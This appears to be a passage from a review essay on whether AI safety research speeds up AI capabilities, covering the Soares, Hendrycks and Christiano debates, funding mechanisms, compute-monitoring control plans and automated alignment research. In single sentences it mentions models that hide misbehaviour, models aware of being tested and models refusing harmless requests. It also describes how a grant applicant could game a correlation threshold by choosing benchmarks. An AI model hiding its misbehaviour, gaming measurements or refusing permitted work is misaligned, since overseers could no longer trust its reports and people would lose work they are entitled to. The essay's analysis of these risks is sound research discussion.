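Soares rejected most arguments of the form "my research advances capabilities, but it advances alignment more", mainly because they treat all alignment research as interchangeable. Many people can study the behaviour of current models at the same time, but other work has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on the one before, and adding people does not speed it up much. His example is Einstein's general relativity, which he thinks would have been hard to produce without someone spending years rethinking the basic concepts.

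In his simplified example, alignment requires 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, one fewer than alignment requires. The project would do more harm than good even if it also produced 900 researcher-years of work that could be done in parallel.

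This argument also applies to the trend test, because safety scores measure results that researchers can already obtain, and don't record the loss when a project leaves the field a year less to think. How strong the argument is depends on how much of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. Soares thinks a great deal does, citing the history of mathematics and physics, while a researcher who expects to align AI by finding and fixing failures in working models would expect much less. The argument also assumes that the steps take people years. AI systems that can do research might complete some of them in days, although that would help only with steps whose results someone can check.

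Soares did not oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He was more favourable to theoretical work on the foundations of intelligence, as long as researchers were careful about what they published. He thought this work might help with the sequential part of the problem.

A commenter on Soares's post added that researchers can easily rationalise these comparisons. Most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can reach almost any conclusion about the balance, and they will want to conclude that their own work is good. Fixing the safety and capability measures before the experiment leaves less room for rationalisation.

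### The cost of avoiding useful work

Hendrycks and Christiano debated how strictly researchers should avoid externalities soon after the release of ChatGPT. Christiano argued that refusing to do any safety work that makes AI more useful would mean giving up realistic approaches in return for small delays. A project that produces 10 units of safety and one of capability may be better than one that produces a single unit of safety and no capability. He suggested scoring research as

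value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is the harm done by each unit of acceleration. The first project scores 10 − X and the second scores 1, so the first is better whenever X is less than 9.

Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what matters in the end, but thought that researchers should aim for minimal externalities in practice. Researchers have strong incentives to build better models and are good at finding reasons to do so. If each team estimates its own X, many will choose a low one. A rule against measurable gains in general capability is cruder but harder to bend. A company might ban all gifts from suppliers for the same reason, instead of asking employees to judge which gifts would influence them.

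They also disagreed about what counts as an externality. Hendrycks said that most research on adversarial robustness, which protects models from inputs designed to fool them, does not improve general capability. Christiano replied that unreliable models are a major obstacle to selling AI products, so any method that makes models reliable in practice will increase their value. Hendrycks answered that value to customers is not the same as general capability. A more robust image classifier may be worth more to a carmaker even if it is slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs.

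This distinction matters for the trend test, which measures only general capability. A safety method can pass the test with no externality and still attract investment that pays for larger models. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that this happens but consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They note that objecting to every indirect effect would rule out even talking about the risks of AI, because doing so draws attention to the field.

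Christiano was sympathetic to a narrower rule. He thought safety researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study them, because they could usually wait and do the same work once others had built them. Avoiding useful safety work indefinitely is different, because then nobody may ever do it.

### Problems that larger models will fix

Some safety problems shrink as models improve, and there is a good case for leaving those to capability researchers, though it depends on timing. Christiano argued that the relevant question is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Today's models are too weak to take over the world, so making them smarter sooner brings forward the date when a takeover becomes possible rather than preventing one.

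For example, suppose models make a serious error in 8% of tasks and each generation halves the rate, to 4%, then 2%, then 1%. If companies wait for the 1% generation before letting models run power stations, they won't need a separate method to reduce errors. If they hand over control one generation earlier, the error rate will be twice what it should be, and a method that halves it now would be valuable even though a larger model would later make it unnecessary.

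Hendrycks and Woodside argue that future systems may be very good at detecting attacks, but future attackers will be very good too, so safety depends on the difference between them. It also takes time to establish that a safety method works. They cite the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, for which one supposed proof was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw.

Christiano accepted that faster progress reduces some risks, such as a crash caused by a poor driving system. He thought these risks were mostly not catastrophic and made up only a small part of the potential harm. The argument for leaving a problem for scale to solve is therefore stronger for ordinary errors than for harms that only a very capable system could cause.

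### What drives progress

The size of a capability externality depends on where progress comes from. A clever idea from a safety team changes little if progress comes mostly from buying more chips, but could matter more if progress comes mostly from better algorithms.

Christiano believed that spending money on larger models mattered more than clever ideas. He guessed that adding 10% more people to capability research would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, and that if 10% of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed it up by less than 1%. By December 2026 there was evidence that algorithms mattered more than this view suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He reports that most of the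 Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much difference this makes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With 10% more labour and the same computing power for experiments, software progress is 5.4% faster (1.1^0.55 ≈ 1.054). If software accounts for half of all progress and larger training runs for the rest, the overall speed-up is 2.7%, close to Christiano's guess. If software accounts for 90%, it is 4.8%. Kaplan's finding therefore gives more reason to worry about externalities, but on these assumptions it less than doubles the average effect. A few methods may have much larger effects than the average, because every company can adopt a good algorithm.

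A single method's effect on capabilities can be expressed as time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a safety method also reduced the compute needed by 10%, and nobody else would have found it, its effect would equal ln(1/0.9)/ln 6 of a year, or about three weeks, of software progress.

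A small experiment can badly underestimate this figure. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help much more in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, an algorithm makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. At Epoch AI's rate, those gains equal 19 days and about nine months of progress. Similarly, training on human feedback at Anthropic made small models worse at many tests and larger models better. A safety team that measures externalities only on a small model could therefore mistake a capability gain for a loss.

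Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A safety team's idea may do little for capabilities until a company spends heavily on testing and scaling it, in which case the company shares responsibility for the gain.

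More efficient algorithms can also weaken plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that some of these plans allow companies to publish their algorithms because only monitored clusters could use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. The wider effects of publishing a method would then include what the people running those clusters could do with it.

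### Rules for safety funding

Most commitments to safety research specify how much to spend. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and a group led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could meet either target by relabelling capability research, so some recent proposals also address what the money buys.

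Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary organisation that helps AI companies share computing power, data and discoveries. It would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the faster progress that results, and spend the money on alignment research. Some of this research would improve capabilities too. If ρ is the proportion that leaks in this way, safety knowledge grows with 1 − ρ and capability speeds up with ρ. Kapelko shows that the fund can stay ahead of the leading company only if

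ρ < τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ)

Here α is how much safety progress a given sum buys, and κ is how much capability that progress adds when it leaks. L* is the safety progress still needed, Γ is how far the leading company is from the point where racing to release its system becomes worthwhile, and τ is the time available for safety research before release.

Suppose τΓα is 3 and L*κ is 1. The fund can then tolerate leakage of up to 75%. If the leading company gets closer and Γ falls by two-thirds, the limit drops to 50%. Above the limit, more money does not help, because the extra research speeds up capabilities too much. In a stricter version of the model, which adds up safety knowledge over time, any leakage eventually makes extra money counterproductive.

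Kapelko therefore wants the organisation to fund only projects whose measured capabilities correlation is below a fixed threshold. Funders could check this number, but it does not measure what the formula requires. A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark, not a research project, and a correlation of 80% does not mean that 80% of a grant ends up advancing capabilities.

An applicant whose method improves everything could exploit this gap by reporting results on a benchmark of jailbreak resistance, where the correlation is low, and leaving out the tests that show the broader gain. The applicant could also choose which models to include when calculating the correlation, or pick the scoring rule that gives the lowest figure.

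The applicant could also pass a 40% threshold by using a poor benchmark, because random error lowers the measured correlation. The measured correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability (the share of the variation between models that is real). If the true correlation is 80% and the reliability is only 25%, the measured correlation is 80% × 0.5, or 40%.

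The rule could also exclude good projects. A method that makes models much more truthful than their capability predicts would fail the rule if the only available truthfulness benchmark correlated with capability, even though the method makes the kind of differential progress that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted.

Kapelko argues that even a weak version of the rule would be no worse than current practice, in which funders do not measure correlation. It would be worse, however, if it moved money from honest applicants to those better at choosing benchmarks. A funder could make cheating harder by choosing the tests itself, running them on the same model with and without the funded method, and repeating them on a larger model. The funder would then be measuring the project's own effects and could apply the trend test to them.

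Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where extra computing power for safety should come from. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It reaches the most advanced AI in 18 months, with an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8% lowers the risk to 58%. Using most of the extra compute early lowers it to 51%, because safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows.

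Taking compute from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that this becomes the cheaper option when capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%.

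The model also shows the value of measuring capability externalities. Gan compares 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research does not advance capability, a regulator who must set fixed shares without knowing which assumption is true faces a risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than one who knows. With externalities, the difference is as much as 5.9 points in the main case. Finding out whether externalities exist would eliminate that difference, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

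In Gan's model, the uninformed regulator does worse because it spends too little on safety. The regulator has promised to limit delays and losses to customers. Safety research that also advances capability makes those promises easier to keep, which leaves room for more safety research. Kapelko treats the same capability gain as pure harm. The models reach different conclusions because Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline, while Kapelko's fund is trying to win a race. Both models use assumed numbers, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for estimating the size of any risk.

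Kaplan's article discusses another approach, in which companies would limit capability until safety catches up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Most of the methods whose safety label is disputed are applied at that later stage or to finished models, so a limit based only on loss would miss the capability they add.

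### Automated research

AI systems now do much of the work of developing new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts the figure below 50% after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have bought. Outsiders cannot easily determine which estimate is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

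None of these figures shows whether safety research has sped up as much as capability research. Suppose each field advances one step a year. If automation makes capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, safety research will fall two steps further behind each year, even though its researchers are more productive.

One reason to expect such a gap is that an AI agent can try hundreds of ideas if a computer can score each one, and capabilities are often easier to score than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that hides its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether a safety method has worked. The paper recommends that companies track how much AI speeds up each kind of research, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI performs research tasks.

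In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents worked on safety problems that are easy to score. The agents cost about $4 an hour and took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal for reducing a known failure. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This gives some reason to hope that each generation of models can help align the next, although the audit covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix.

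The study does not establish differential progress, because it set no limit on gains in general capability. In the main experiments, the researchers rejected a method if it clearly lowered a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, they also rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. These checks protect against an alignment tax and some other side effects, but not against capability externalities. Large externalities are unlikely, since each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one chip and could not copy from a stronger model. But a method that improved safety only by making the model more capable would pass the capability check. Reporting the gains alongside the losses would take little extra work and would let readers apply the trend test.

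The researchers expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability in some areas. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Agents also cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to new tests.

People still have to decide which failures to measure. The researchers suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also propose training a model to predict failures that nobody has measured yet, based on a new system's training, its capabilities and the failures of earlier versions. This model would learn from failures that people had already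 found, so it might miss a kind that nobody had noticed.
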